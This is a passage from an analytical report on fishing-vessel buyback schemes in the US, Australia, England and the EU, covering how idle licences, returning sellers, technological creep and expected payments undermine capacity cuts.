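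The Department of Commerce disputed this part of the count, arguing that a seller who buys an existing boat adds no capacity because the number of boats stays the same. GAO answered that the number of boats is too narrow a measure, since the eight boats had nearly doubled their catch under new owners and some sellers had paid for extra gear. GAO's argument is stronger on this evidence, although comparing two years for eight boats can't show whether the catch rose because of more energetic owners or a better season. Commerce had a stronger case about captains and crew. A seller who takes a job on someone else's boat usually adds little to what the fleet can catch, and GAO accepted that this could be so. The count of 22 people whose main work was still groundfish therefore overstates the capacity that came back.

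The survey also relies on sellers' own accounts, and GAO did not interview 19 of the 73. Among those it did interview, 48 per cent were still active in groundfish. The share for all 73 would be 36 per cent even if all 19 had left groundfish, and 62 per cent if all had stayed.

### Lobster, Oregon and Alaska

The sellers who switched to lobster joined a fishery that a 1999 federal assessment had found substantially overfished in the Gulf of Maine and inshore from Cape Cod through Long Island Sound. GAO's survey found nine sellers fishing for lobster, which implies about 12 in total if the sellers it missed behaved the same way. GAO did not report how much lobster they caught before or after they sold, so their effect on the stock is unknown.

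Washington State's salmon buybacks offer firmer evidence, because officials could look up the sellers in catch records. The state ran three between 1976 and 1986, for $20.5 million. In 1995 and 1996 it spent about $9.3 million of federal money on 436 permits from the fleet that fished the coast and the Columbia River. Their vessels had taken about 24 per cent of that fleet's catch. In 1998 it spent another $4.7 million, a quarter of it from state funds, on 391 permits from that fleet and the larger one in Puget Sound. Their vessels had taken about 14 per cent of the two fleets' combined catch.

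Washington bought 827 permits in all and left the boats with their owners. It barred some sellers from its own salmon fishery for ten years, but they could still fish in other states. GAO gave the sellers' names to officials in Oregon and Alaska, who found 49 of the sellers catching salmon in Oregon and 180 in Alaska in the 1998 records. Those 229 are more than a quarter of the sellers, and a larger share if some sold more than one permit.

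The sellers in Oregon had raised their salmon catch by more than 70 per cent since 1994. Those in Alaska caught less salmon than in 1994 but more than three times as much of other fish. The buybacks were not the only cause of these increases, because many Washington salmon fishers already worked in several states. In a state survey in January 2000, almost a third of the 693 permit holders who replied also held permits from Alaska, Oregon or California. With salmon failing in Washington, they had reason to fish elsewhere even without a buyback. GAO did not compare the sellers with similar fishers who kept their permits, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the payment.

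Within Washington, the reduction lasted at least through 1998. The number of salmon permits fell from 2,476 in 1994 to about 1,530 in 1998. About 770 of the holders who left sold their permits to the state. About 180 others gave up their permits without being paid, which suggests that some of the 770 would also have left without payment.

The scheme's design had little to do with this success, because the state did nothing to stop other permit holders from fishing more. They had little reason to do so, since the salmon catch fell by 40 per cent between 1994 and 1998 and weak demand abroad cut the value of what was left. The number of permits with no landings rose from 485 in 1994 to 892 in 1998, well over half of those remaining. GAO warned that if fish and prices recovered, the holders would probably come back. In the Bering Sea pollock fishery, by contrast, Congress barred extra factory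 trawlers, so the reduction there did not depend on poor fishing.

### Buying the unused licences: Australia's 1997 scheme

An agency can try to reduce latent capacity by buying some of it. Australia did this in its South East Trawl Fishery, which then had about 100 boats and stretched from south of Sydney around Victoria and Tasmania to South Australia. Managers had introduced transferable quotas for 16 species in 1992, expecting the fleet to shrink as owners traded quota, but it hardly did. For most of these species, the total allowable catch was more than the fleet could or would catch, so the quotas did not limit anyone's catch and few owners traded. Many owners also thought the first allocation was unfair, and some went to court.

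In 1997 the government offered money to settle these disputes and to cut the fleet. *Capacity reduction, quota trading and productivity* (Fox, Grafton and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government spent about A$4 million. It paid A$2.35 million to 18 fishers to avoid further litigation over quota, and A$1.7 million to buy the licences of 27 fishers. Fourteen of these licences were active and 13 were dormant.

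The licences cost about A$63,000 each on average, close to the A$60,000 that a boat licence sold for on the market beforehand. If the 13 dormant ones would never have come back into use, the government in effect paid about A$121,000 for each working boat it removed, but if most of them would have, it paid about the market price. Fox and colleagues report that the active fleet fell from 108 boats to 94, but this is just 108 minus the 14 active licences, so it does not show whether other idle licences came back into use afterwards.

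The buyback made the remaining licences more valuable, and their price rose from A$60,000 to A$85,000 immediately afterwards. A licence is an option to fish, so its value should rise when people expect fishing to become more profitable. The higher price makes it more expensive for sellers to return to the fishery, but it also makes the next buyback more expensive and gives holders of idle licences a reason to keep them.

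Frank Meere was less positive in *Structural Adjustment in Australia’s South East Trawl Fishery*, a presentation published by the OECD, where he described the purchases as a "small amount of real effort". He still judged the scheme a success "in its own way", because the lawsuits stopped and managers could at last bring in a proper plan for the fishery. He thought owners were adjusting only slowly afterwards, partly because the market for second-hand trawlers was poor.

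Evidence on how hard the remaining boats fished is patchy. Fox and colleagues had records for about 30 boats in each year. Average crew hours (crew members multiplied by hours spent trawling) fell from about 4,100 a boat in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2000, so these boats do not seem to have made up for the departures by working longer. But the average boat in the sample also grew from 63 to 94 tonnes, and the sample varied from year to year, so the figures don't show how total effort changed.

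Under the national package of 2005–06, the government bought 59 boat rights, each allowing one boat to work in the fishery. That was half the number in the trawl sector, and The Fish Site reports that fishing effort fell to 58,000 hours in 2007. In 2022–23 the government committed another A$20 million to buy boat rights in the same fishery. The federal fisheries department, DAFF, said it would not target particular boat rights because holders could transfer them freely. This is a fair reason, since an owner who sells an active boat's right can buy an idle one and keep fishing. When rights are transferable, the effect of a buyback depends on whether the total number left is small enough to limit how many boats fish.

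The 2022–23 buyback was meant to reduce total fishing effort. Alongside it, managers closed large areas to trawling and Danish seining, a method that herds fish into a net with long ropes, to protect jackass morwong and other species at risk. Closures usually push boats onto the grounds still open. AFMA (2026), the fishery's regulator, reports that it held back increases in the catch limits of the main commercial species, even where scientific advice supported them, so that the fleet would not expand outside the closed areas.

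### Capping unused licences without payment: England

England restricted unused licences instead of buying them, which was cheaper. Its boats of 10 metres and under share a pool of quota, and a regulator limits how much each boat may take from it in a given period. When idle boats start fishing, the active ones must share the pool with them. In 2009 the fisheries ministry put a limit of 300 kilograms a year on the licence of any boat in this size group that had caught no quota species (those with a legal catch limit) from 2006 to 2008.

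After the cap, many other licences were still unused or barely used. Defra's *Consultation on reducing latent capacity in the English 10 metre and under* (2015) counted 2,625 boats in the fleet, of which 755 were already capped. Another 386 boats had caught no quota species from 2010 to 2013, and 291 had landed under 300 kilograms in each of those years. Together these 677 made up about 35 per cent of the uncapped licences. Some 256 of the 1,856 boats entitled to fish freely for crab and lobster had not used that right. The ministry was moving more quota to small boats and feared that owners would revive idle licences to share in it.

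Most of the fishers who answered the ministry's consultation opposed a wider cap, and 283 people signed a petition against it. They argued that small boats depend on switching between species as seasons and markets change, so a licence that looks idle may be a reserve for a bad year. A cap would also lower the market price of such a licence without compensation, while raising the value of everybody else's. Some pointed out that boats that left quota uncaught had helped both the stock and the boats sharing the pool, and would now lose out as a result. Others warned that owners would start fishing simply to build up or defend a catch record. That objection is serious. A single cap based on past years can't change what owners did then, but a second cap within six years gives them reason to expect a third.

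Several respondents asked the government to buy the licences instead. In its reply of December 2015, Defra called decommissioning an inefficient way of dealing with latent capacity. It saw no value for taxpayers in compensating people who had earned nothing from these species for four years, but it was willing to discuss an industry-funded scheme. It did make concessions on the terms. The restrictions would be temporary, with a review by the end of 2020. The cap would be 350 kilograms, including for boats capped in 2009, and owners could appeal. A boat with a suspended shellfish right could still land up to five lobsters or crawfish and 25 crabs a day from its pots or nets.

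Regulators temporarily lifted the cap at various times from 2020 onwards, which gave a rough test of how much capacity it had been holding back. According to Defra's *Government response* (2024), three of the capped boats caught more than 350 kilograms in 2020, and 17 out of 427 did in 2023. The capped boats' total catch of quota species rose from 4 tonnes to 22.9 tonnes over those years, but that was under 1 per cent of what the small-boat fleet took from the pool. Quota was not scarce, because the pool had more than doubled to 12,800 tonnes and the fleet caught only 24 per cent of it in 2023. In December 2024 the ministry announced that it would lift the cap permanently.

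The test was weak. Owners told officials that they would need new gear or a new boat to catch more, and few people invest when a cap may return next year. The catch of the capped boats had also grown almost sixfold in three years, though from a tiny base. Still, the test suggests that most of these licences were idle for reasons other than the cap, such as age, other work or a preference for crab, and that the fishers who had called the threat exaggerated had a point.

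Most of New England's idle permits also stayed unused. Even if all 62 revived boats came from the 691 permits that had landed nothing in 1996, fewer than one in ten of those permits came back into use. That was still enough to undo part of the buyback, because there were nearly nine unused permits for every boat the agency paid to remove.

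## Rising catching power of the boats that remain

Even if no idle permit comes back into use and no seller returns, the boats left after a buyback keep gaining catching power, which is known as capacity creep. The gain is hard to notice from one season to the next, but over a decade or two it can outweigh a large cut.

### How a boat of the same size catches more

Eigaard (2010) treats a boat's catch as the product of three things: how well its gear catches the fish in its path, how dense the fish are where it works, and how much of the trip it spends fishing. The doctoral thesis, *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries*, draws on interviews with Danish skippers, gear makers and shipyards.

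Better gear raises the catching power of the remaining boats. A twin trawl, in which one boat tows two nets side by side, sweeps a path about a third wider than a single net does with the same engine. Thinner and stronger netting has also let owners tow bigger nets without a matching increase in drag.

Electronics mostly raise the second. An echo sounder shows fish beneath the boat, sonar searches the water around it, and satellite navigation helps the skipper return to a good spot. Precise positioning also lets skippers fish ground they used to avoid, such as stony reefs. Large Danish gillnetters use sonar to set their nets close to wrecks.

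Winches, net drums and tougher gear raise the share of time at sea spent fishing. Danish seine fishers told Eigaard that the ratio of fishing time to other time at sea had doubled in 25 years. If fishing time rose from one hour in two to two hours in three, a day at sea would yield a third more fish, an increase of about 1.2 per cent a year. This evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is clear.

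The three factors multiply, so modest gains compound. A net that is 10 per cent more effective, grounds with 5 per cent more fish and 8 per cent more fishing time together raise the catch by 25 per cent, without changing the boat's tonnage or engine rating.

Crews also need time to learn to use new equipment, so one purchase raises a boat's catching power over several years. The best figures come from a study of Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery that compared trawlers with and without satellite navigation (GPS). It is quoted in *Effort creep in tuna fishery stock assessments* (Hoyle, 2023), a draft review for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission. A GPS set alone raised a trawler's fishing power by 4 per cent. With a plotter, which draws the boat's track on a chart, the gain was 7 per cent in the first year, 9 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third.

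A compulsory scheme had taken 30 per cent of every owner's fishing units in this fishery. If all the remaining boats gained 12 per cent in catching power, the 70 per cent of units left would catch as much as 78 per cent did before. Plotters alone could thus offset more than a quarter of the cut, although boats that already had one when the cut came would gain less.

Not all investment raises catches. Eigaard interviewed skippers from about a tenth of the Danish fleet of bottom trawlers and gillnetters. The most common reason they gave for investing was to catch more, but many had wanted comfort, safety, lower costs or a better price for their fish. Some of these changes can reduce the catch, for example when a crew spends time processing fish on board. Larger boats got GPS sooner than small ones, so a buyback that mainly attracts small, old boats may leave in the fleet the owners who adopt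 new equipment fastest.

### What owners buy when the rules limit something else

A rule that caps tonnage, engine power or days at sea gives owners a reason to spend on whatever it does not cap. Economists call this input substitution. It is more than ordinary technical progress, because the rule affects what owners spend on.

Tonnage limits are easy to work around. According to a text from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, two boats with identical hulls can have different tonnages because of their internal construction. The text also cites research showing that owners can redesign a boat to catch more without adding tonnage, and that one large boat may outfish two or more smaller ones with the same total tonnage.

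When the Faroe Islands replaced catch limits with limits on fishing effort, boats that trawled in pairs for saithe, a relative of cod, began to catch 50 per cent more of it per day. According to Eigaard, the owners had replaced old vessels with modern ones that had the same recorded tonnage and engine power but towed faster and for longer.

Faroese longliners fish with long lines of baited hooks and have yearly limits on fishing days. From 1986 to 2002, they set about 1.3 per cent more hooks per day each year, which adds up to 23 per cent more hooks over 16 years for the same number of days. Eigaard thinks this explains part of the gap between intended and actual fishing pressure, and contributed to the poor state of the islands' cod and haddock.

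Whether a change counts as creep therefore depends on the unit in the rule. Setting more hooks per day is creep if the rule counts days, but recorded effort if it counts hooks. Better bait would still go unrecorded under a rule that counts hooks. Engine power is a reasonable guide to what a trawler can catch, because it limits the size of the net, but a poor one for boats that fish with longlines or set nets. It can mislead even for trawlers, because two small boats can tow one net between them. Bastardie, Wakeford and colleagues (2026) note in *How to ensure sustainable fisheries while renewing the EU fishing fleet* that such a pair can catch more than the two boats would separately, partly because neither boat scares the fish away by passing directly over them.

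Caps can also distort the design of boats. From 1997 the European Union allowed extra "safety tonnage" for changes that made boats safer, but did not clearly define what qualified. On vessels over 15 metres, owners could increase total tonnage by 35 to 70 per cent, but could enlarge the space below deck by only 10 per cent. They added closed spaces, cargo and gear above the deck, which raised the centre of gravity and made the boats less stable. Bastardie and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety may have got worse as a result. The allowance was little used between 2003 and 2013, when only Spain took it up, for 3,776 tonnes in all.

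Substitution has limits because each further gain from an uncapped input tends to cost more than the last, so a cap on engine power still restrains a trawler. A rule can also stop technical change if it covers enough of the operation. Hoyle cites a history of the Dutch herring fishery, where the law prevented changes in method and there was almost no innovation for more than 300 years. Few managers would want that, because it would also rule out safer boats and nets that spare young fish.

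### Engines more powerful than their papers

Recorded capacity can also be wrong. An owner who declares an engine of 200 kilowatts but runs it at 260 can tow a bigger net than the declared power would allow. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2011 that the European Commission thought regulators were failing to measure engine power properly in many cases.

EU rules required governments to certify new, replaced and modified engines of more than 120 kilowatts. The rules applied from January 2012 to boats under limits on fishing effort and from January 2013 to all boats. Governments also had to check declared engine power against other data for a sample of boats, and to inspect an engine physically if the data suggested its power exceeded the licensed amount. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2013) found that by the end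 of November 2012 eleven countries had adopted a sampling plan, nine had promised one and two had done neither. Some countries were not meeting the monitoring obligations at all.

Under-declaration affects the measured size of a cut only if it changes over time. If every engine is 20 per cent stronger than declared at both the start and the end, a recorded fall of 29 per cent is accurate. But if the declarations were accurate at the start and the remaining engines were 10 per cent stronger than declared by the end, a recorded fall from 100 to 71 would really be a fall from 100 to about 78. Buybacks could widen this gap if owners with accurate papers sold more often than owners with under-declared engines.

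A creep rate based on the rise in catch per declared kilowatt already includes any growth in under-declared engine power. Adding a separate correction for under-declaration would count that growth twice and overstate the growth in effective capacity.

### The Court's estimate for the European Union

In the same audit, the Court estimated how creep had affected the fleets of the 12 countries that made up the European Union in 1992. The calculation takes three steps:

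1. Between 1992 and 2008 the recorded capacity of these fleets, in tonnage and engine power, fell by 29 per cent. If the 1992 fleet is 100, the 2008 fleet is 71.
2. The Commission's 2008 review of fisheries policy had put creep at around 3 per cent a year. Over 16 years that compounds to 1.03 to the power of 16, which is 1.60, so each remaining unit could catch 60 per cent more than in 1992.
3. Multiplying the two gives 71 × 1.60, or about 114. Effective capacity had risen by 14 per cent while recorded capacity fell by 29 per cent.

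The result depends on applying 3 per cent creep every year to fleets as different as Danish trawlers and small Greek boats, although that rate is a rounded average. Multiplying by 71 also treats every unit of 1992 capacity as equally good at catching fish. The Court assumed that older vessels leave first but made no separate allowance for their lower catching power. If each unit that left had caught a fifth less than the average, the fleet would have lost only about 23 per cent of its catching power, and effective capacity would have risen by 23 per cent instead of 14.

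The estimate is most sensitive to the creep rate. If creep had been about 2.2 per cent a year, effective capacity would have been the same in 2008 as in 1992. At any lower rate, the Court's method would show a fall.

### How long a cut lasts

A simple formula gives the time that creep takes to cancel a cut. Let K be the fleet's capacity before the cut, r the share removed and g the yearly rate of creep. Just after the cut, capacity is K(1 − r). After T years of creep it is K(1 − r)(1 + g)^T. Creep has cancelled the cut when this equals K again, so

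(1 − r)(1 + g)^T = 1

and taking logarithms gives

T = −ln(1 − r) / ln(1 + g).

Creep of 3 per cent a year offsets a 29 per cent cut in capacity in about 11.6 years (T = 0.342 / 0.0296). It offsets a 10 per cent cut in 3.6 years and a 50 per cent cut in 23.4 years.

The formula assumes a single cut at the start, whereas the European fleets shrank gradually over the 16 years. The fall from 100 to 71 is about 2.1 per cent a year. Creep of 3 per cent a year more than offset this, so effective capacity grew by about 0.8 per cent a year. To keep effective capacity level, the fleets would have had to shrink by 2.9 per cent a year, or 38 per cent in all, and to keep shrinking after 2008.

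A manager can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to buy. Suppose a stock can support a fleet of 85 units and the present fleet has 100. Buying 15 units meets the target at first, but with creep of 3 per cent a year, the fleet must shrink to 63 units to be no stronger after ten years than 85 of today's units. The manager must therefore remove 37 units, more than twice as many, or plan further cuts. Buying all 37 at the start would leave too few boats to take the available catch in the early years, so smaller cuts repeated on a schedule may be better.

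### Measured rates of creep

Catch figures alone don't show how fast boats' catching power is rising, because falling fish stocks hide the increase. Hoyle cites an estimate that the world's fishing fleets caught fewer tonnes for each unit of engine power and time at sea in 2012 than in 1950, despite new equipment. Researchers have to separate the effect of better boats from the effect of scarcer fish, and each method has its own bias.

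The prawn study compared boats that had a device with boats that didn't. This method shows clearly what one device does, provided the analyst allows for the chance that better skippers buy it first. But it needs records of each boat's equipment, which analysts often can't get, and it misses the effect of anything those records leave out.

Another method estimates the fleet's trend in catch rates twice, once treating all boats alike and once allowing for differences between individual boats. The gap between the two trends measures how much the fleet improved as some boats replaced others. Hoyle warns that this usually underestimates the rise in catching power, because it leaves out new equipment on existing boats and what their crews learn.

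Researchers can also fish with old and new gear side by side. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* compared traps that Norwegian fishers had used over almost a century in this way. Two-chamber traps, introduced in the 1980s, caught more lobsters and a wider range of sizes. Uncorrected catch rates suggested that the stock had been stable since then, but rates corrected for the better traps showed a large decline. Managers who relied on the uncorrected rates would have thought that the fleet was the right size for the stock.

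Creep also differs between species that the same boats catch. Hoyle reviews estimates for tuna longliners, which began to set their hooks deeper in the 1970s. Between 1950 and 1990, greater depth raised the boats' ability to catch bigeye tuna by 39 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent a year. It raised their ability to catch yellowfin tuna by only 1 per cent over the whole period, too little to distinguish from zero. Changes in bait may have doubled the boats' catching power for bigeye and halved it for yellowfin. A single average rate for a fleet that catches several species may therefore fit none of them well.

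Several studies have combined estimates of how fast catching power grows in different fisheries. *Technological development in fisheries management*, a 2014 review by Eigaard and colleagues, gives an average of 3.2 per cent a year. In 2019 Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly gathered 51 estimates, most of them between 2 and 4 per cent. SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years* gives their average as 2 per cent, which would double a fleet's catching power in 35 years.

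Palomares and Pauly also found that longer studies gave lower rates. Hoyle reports the curve they fitted:

yearly creep in per cent = 13.8 × (length of study in years)^−0.511

A ten-year study would be expected to find catching power rising by about 4.3 per cent a year, a 50-year study 1.9 per cent and a 100-year study 1.3 per cent. Palomares and Pauly thought this was because researchers tend to measure this creep when an effective new device has just arrived, and publish the result to correct for it. The rate during a burst of adoption then looks normal. Scherrer and Galbraith objected in 2020 that long studies underestimate creep, because they tend to leave out equipment that owners add to existing boats and the knowledge that crews build up. Hoyle agrees that 1.3 per cent is probably too low for a century.

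If both arguments are right, the long-run rate lies between the two ends of the curve. The curve gives about 3.3 per cent for a study of 16 years, the length of the Court's period, so the Commission's 3 per cent is not extreme. But the curve describes fisheries that researchers chose to study, and these may have changed faster than most.

Global estimates of the growth in catching power vary with the method used. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* estimated it from rises in catch per unit of effort that changes in fish stocks could not explain. The average was 3.5 per cent a year, with 1.4 per cent for industrial fleets and 5 per cent for small-scale fishers. A small boat can gain far more from its first engine or echo sounder than a trawler can from replacing an old one. *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* simulated fish and fishers through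 the twentieth century, and technical progress of about 5 per cent a year accounted for most of the trend in catches. Errors in how such a model represents prices, costs or fish stocks can distort its estimate of progress, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of boats.

The next table applies these rates to the Court's calculation and to the formula for T.

| Yearly creep | EU-12 effective capacity, 1992 to 2008 | Years for creep to cancel a 29 per cent cut |
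|---|---|---|
| 1.4 per cent | down 11 per cent | 24.6 |
| 2 per cent | down 3 per cent | 17.3 |
| 3 per cent | up 14 per cent | 11.6 |
| 3.2 per cent | up 18 per cent | 10.9 |
| 3.5 per cent | up 23 per cent | 10.0 |
| 5 per cent | up 55 per cent | 7.0 |

Europe's effective capacity may therefore have fallen slightly over the period or risen by much more than the Court calculated. It is safer to conclude that creep cancelled most or all of the recorded cut, unless the industrial rate of 1.4 per cent applied to the whole fleet. Hoyle recommends that scientists who assess stocks try a range of creep rates, and says that zero is rarely plausible. An agency planning a buyback could also test its plan against a range of rates.

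### A missed target and a real effect

The Court's figure of a 14 per cent rise in effective capacity shows that European policy failed to bring fleets into line with fish stocks, but not that the buybacks achieved nothing. If the whole 1992 fleet had stayed and every boat had gained 60 per cent in catching power, capacity in 2008 would have been 160 instead of 114, taking 1992 as 100. The shrinkage therefore made the fleet 29 per cent weaker than it would otherwise have been, the same percentage as before the boats' catching power grew.

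The gap would be narrower if the departed boats had been slow to improve. If they had gained only 1 per cent a year, their 29 units would have grown to 34 by 2008 instead of 46.5, and the fleet without any cut would have reached 148. The reduction would have been 34 units out of 148, or 23 per cent. Buybacks tend to attract old and poorly equipped boats, so some adjustment of this kind is probably right, but an agency can make it only if it knows something about the boats it bought.

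Buybacks also don't account for all of the shrinkage. The Court listed falling stocks, fuel prices, mergers and better technology alongside decommissioning aid as reasons the fleets got smaller each year. Under a catch limit, technological creep can drive boats out of a fishery while raising the catching power of those that stay. If the fleet may land 10,000 tonnes and each boat can catch 3 per cent more every year, fewer boats can earn a living, and some owners leave without payment.

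Creep in catching power does the most harm where managers limit boats or fishing days but not the catch, because the extra power then directly increases the catch. Bastardie and colleagues expect that managers who rely on such limits will have to keep cutting fishing effort as boats become more efficient.

### Creep that the buyback pays for

Creep that would not have happened without the scheme is leakage. Sellers can cause it, as in New England, where seven spent buyback money on gear for another boat they owned. Denmark and Spain let some owners transfer fishing rights to another boat or another fisher after collecting buyback aid, while France and Poland cancelled the rights. The Court noted that the transfers gave owners extra resources for their remaining fishing businesses.

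Leakage can also come from owners who were never paid, because a buyback raises the return on new equipment. In the invented fishery, each of the 100 boats costs $100,000 a year to run and lands $100,000 worth of fish. A new sonar costs $12,000 a year and raises a boat's catch by 10 per cent. Nobody buys it, because the extra fish are worth only $10,000.

The government then buys 20 boats, and this time there are no idle licences. Each remaining boat's catch rises to $140,000. The sonar would now bring in about $14,000, so owners start to buy it. As more boats carry it, the fish thin out and the gain shrinks, but the last owner to buy still gains about $12,200, slightly more than the sonar's $12,000 cost. All 80 boats end up with sonar and fish like 88 of the old ones. Each lands $136,400 worth of fish and pays $112,000 in costs, leaving a profit of $24,400, compared with $40,000 if nobody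 had bought the device. The government paid for 20 boats and got a lasting reduction equivalent to 12, a leakage of 40 per cent, although no boat came back.

The example works only if the sonar costs more than it was worth to a boat before the buyback and less than it is worth afterwards. At $5,000 a year, it would have been worth buying before the buyback, so its spread would be ordinary creep. At $20,000 a year, it would not be worth buying even afterwards. To measure induced creep in a real fishery, researchers would have to compare its equipment purchases with those in a similar fishery that had no buyback.

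The European Fisheries Fund, which paid to scrap boats from 2007, also paid for refits that improved safety, working conditions, hygiene, fish quality, energy efficiency and the selectivity of gear. It could not pay for new boats or bigger fish holds, and the refits were not supposed to increase a boat's ability to catch fish. The European Court of Auditors saw a potential contradiction, because a more efficient engine gets a boat to the grounds faster and a crew with better working conditions handles more fish. The wording of the ban on increasing catching ability varied between language versions of the regulation, and the Commission had not issued enough guidance on what it meant.

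All seven countries the Court visited checked that subsidised work added no tonnage or engine power, but they did not adequately check whether the boats could catch more. In the United Kingdom, the fund helped pay for a propeller nozzle that made a boat faster, and the skipper told the auditors that he was catching more fish as a result. Applicants in Portugal and Denmark often wrote on their forms that catches would rise, although the Court found no evidence of an increase in the Danish projects it examined. The Court gave no total for the effect, because weather, changes in fishing rights and owners' own spending also affect catches. In *EU fisheries subsidies evaluation shows that they contribute to overcapacity* (2011), the environmental group FishSec complained that taxpayers had paid to remove some vessels and modernise others.

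A subsidised refit counts as leakage from a buyback if the analyst is judging the fund as a whole, because it reduces the fund's overall effect, which is what a taxpayer would want to know. It does not count if the analyst is judging only the scrapping payments, since the refit might well have received its grant even if no boat had been scrapped.

The European Union has since tightened its rules on refits. Its current fund can support extra tonnage only on boats under 24 metres, for safety, working conditions or energy efficiency, and only in parts of the fleet that are in balance with the fish available. But Bastardie and colleagues found that in January 2024 every member state's fleet was below its national capacity ceiling, so governments have unused capacity that they could hand out.

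Boat owners now have a new reason to ask for extra capacity. Methanol takes about twice the storage space of marine diesel, and batteries take far more, so a boat that switches fuel without growing must give up room for fish or shorten its trips. Bastardie and colleagues accept that some boats will need the space, but they think it optimistic to assume that owners who receive extra capacity won't use it to catch more fish. They want governments to manage capacity across the whole fleet and record more than tonnage and kilowatts. For boats with a deep-sea permit, EU rules already list such details, including the number of hooks on a longline and the mesh size and fishing time of a trawl.

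## Fishers who expect to be bought out

Idle permits, returning sellers and better sonar undo a buyback's capacity cuts after the agency has paid for them. Owners can also offset the cuts before the buyback begins. If they expect the government to buy surplus boats, they risk less by ordering a new boat or keeping an old one in service, so the fleet may be larger by the time the agency starts buying.

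Some economists had already called buybacks ineffective because boats gradually return afterwards. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, went further and argued that if fishers come to expect buybacks, the schemes generally harm both a fishery's economics and the conservation of its fish. Munro and Clark, in *Fishing Capacity and Resource Management Objectives*, had worked through an earlier version of the 2005 model with numbers. Munro and Sumaila (2002), in *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability*, used the same numbers to dispute the common view that scrapping payments are helpful subsidies, or at worst harmless ones.

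### Why an expected payment adds boats

The argument depends on boats being hard to resell. If owners could always sell a boat for what it cost, a surplus of boats would waste nothing. Munro and Clark compare 200 boats that each fish 360 days a year with 400 that each fish 180 days. If boats can be resold at cost, the two fleets have the same total cost, because the owners in effect rent their boats and can put them to other uses for the rest of the year.

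Most fishing boats, such as cod trawlers, have little value outside fishing, so an owner can't recover most of the price. Once the boat is bought, the owner will keep fishing as long as a trip earns more than its fuel and wages cost. The important decision is whether to buy the boat, which depends on whether its share of all the fishery's future profit is worth more than its price. As long as it is, someone will buy another boat.

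Suppose a fishery with a catch limit earns $100 million a year before the cost of boats, no matter how many boats there are, and the boats share that money equally. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $100 million a year for ever is worth $1,000 million today. If a boat costs $5 million and has no resale value, owners will buy boats until each boat's share of the $1,000 million falls to $5 million, which happens at 200 boats.

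Now suppose that owners expect a buyback, and that the prospect is worth $1 million a boat today on top of what the boat would earn by fishing. A boat now pays for itself if its fishing is worth $4 million, so owners go on buying until there are 250. In general,

number of boats = value of the fishery today ÷ (price of a boat − value today of the expected payment)

An expected payment worth $2 million would bring the fleet to 333 boats, and one worth $4 million to 1,000. The closer the expected payment gets to the price of a boat, the more boats each extra dollar adds.

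If the government then buys 50 of the 250 boats, the fleet falls to 200, the size it would have been without the scheme. Official records would show a cut of a fifth, but the leakage is 100 per cent, even though no boat has come back and no seller was about to retire. Owners have also spent $250 million on boats that nobody would otherwise have built.

### One fishery, with and without warning

In Munro and Clark's example, a fishery has a catch limit of 10,000 tonnes a year and a season of up to 200 days. A boat catches one tonne a day, so 50 boats could take the whole limit. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and a day's fishing costs $500, which leaves $5 million a year before the cost of boats. At 10 per cent interest, with the first year's profit received immediately, those yearly profits are worth $55 million today. A boat costs $500,000, lasts for ever and has no resale value. With entry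 open to all, owners buy 110 boats, which together cost $55 million. They can't recover the $30 million spent on the 60 surplus boats.

Ten years later, the government unexpectedly announces that it will buy enough boats to bring the fleet down to 50 and let nobody else in. Each boat that stays will then earn $100,000 a year, which is worth $1.1 million, so no owner will sell for less. The government pays $66 million for 60 boats. Each seller gets $600,000 more than the boat was worth the day before, and each remaining boat gains the same amount in value. The $30 million is still lost, but the scheme has done no further economic damage, and managers have fewer boats to police.

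If owners had foreseen all this, they would have known from the start that any boat would be worth $1.1 million in year ten, whether they sold it or kept it. Discounted to the start, that is about $424,000, so a $500,000 boat would effectively cost only about $76,000. Munro and Clark calculate that owners would buy 476 boats. The surplus would waste $213 million, seven times as much as if the government had never bought a boat.

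The exact figure is a little high because the calculation counts the profit of year ten twice, once as fishing income and once in the price of the boat, and contains a small division error. Correcting both gives about 445 boats, and the argument still holds.

Certainty matters far more to the result. Munro and Clark concede that nobody has perfect foresight, and the size of the fleet depends heavily on how likely owners think a buyback is. Suppose the government will either buy every surplus boat in year ten or do nothing. With the profits of year ten counted once, the same fishery gives these results:

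| Chance of a buyback, as owners see it | Boats that owners buy |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| 25 per cent | 126 |
| 50 per cent | 154 |
| 75 per cent | 215 |
| Certain | 445 |

An even chance thus adds 40 per cent to the fleet, whereas certainty quadruples it.

The example also assumes that the government will pay whatever it takes. Buying 426 boats at $1.1 million each would cost about $470 million, for a fishery worth $55 million. A government facing 476 boats would almost certainly refuse, and owners could foresee that. A fixed budget is more realistic. Suppose everyone knows from the start that the government will spend $66 million in year ten and no more. In this model, owners as a group spend as much on boats as they expect to get back from fishing and the government combined. The $66 million is worth about $25 million at the start, which pays for 51 extra boats, so owners buy 161 instead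 of 110.

In year ten, the $66 million buys 88 boats at about $750,000 each and leaves 73. If the buyback had been a surprise, the same money would have left 50. The remaining fleet is still smaller than the 110 boats there would have been without a scheme. But 51 of the 88 boats bought existed only because owners expected the money, so 58 per cent of the purchase leaked. For the first ten years, managers must also enforce the catch limit on 161 boats in a fishery that needs 50.

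Munro and Sumaila also consider what happens if the closure to new boats is imperfect, as it usually is. Owners then expect smaller profits after a buyback, so they have less reason to build boats in anticipation of one. But capacity slowly returns and the government needs a second buyback, which owners will probably expect. They argue that capacity could then return in much larger amounts.

### When licences are capped

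In the model, anyone can buy a boat until the buyback begins. Europe's early schemes were fairly similar. According to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, no controls during the first two EU guidance programmes stopped owners from replacing scrapped boats with new ones of the same capacity. Where a firm cap on licences or tonnage already exists, owners can't respond to an expected buyback by adding boats, but they can put off leaving.

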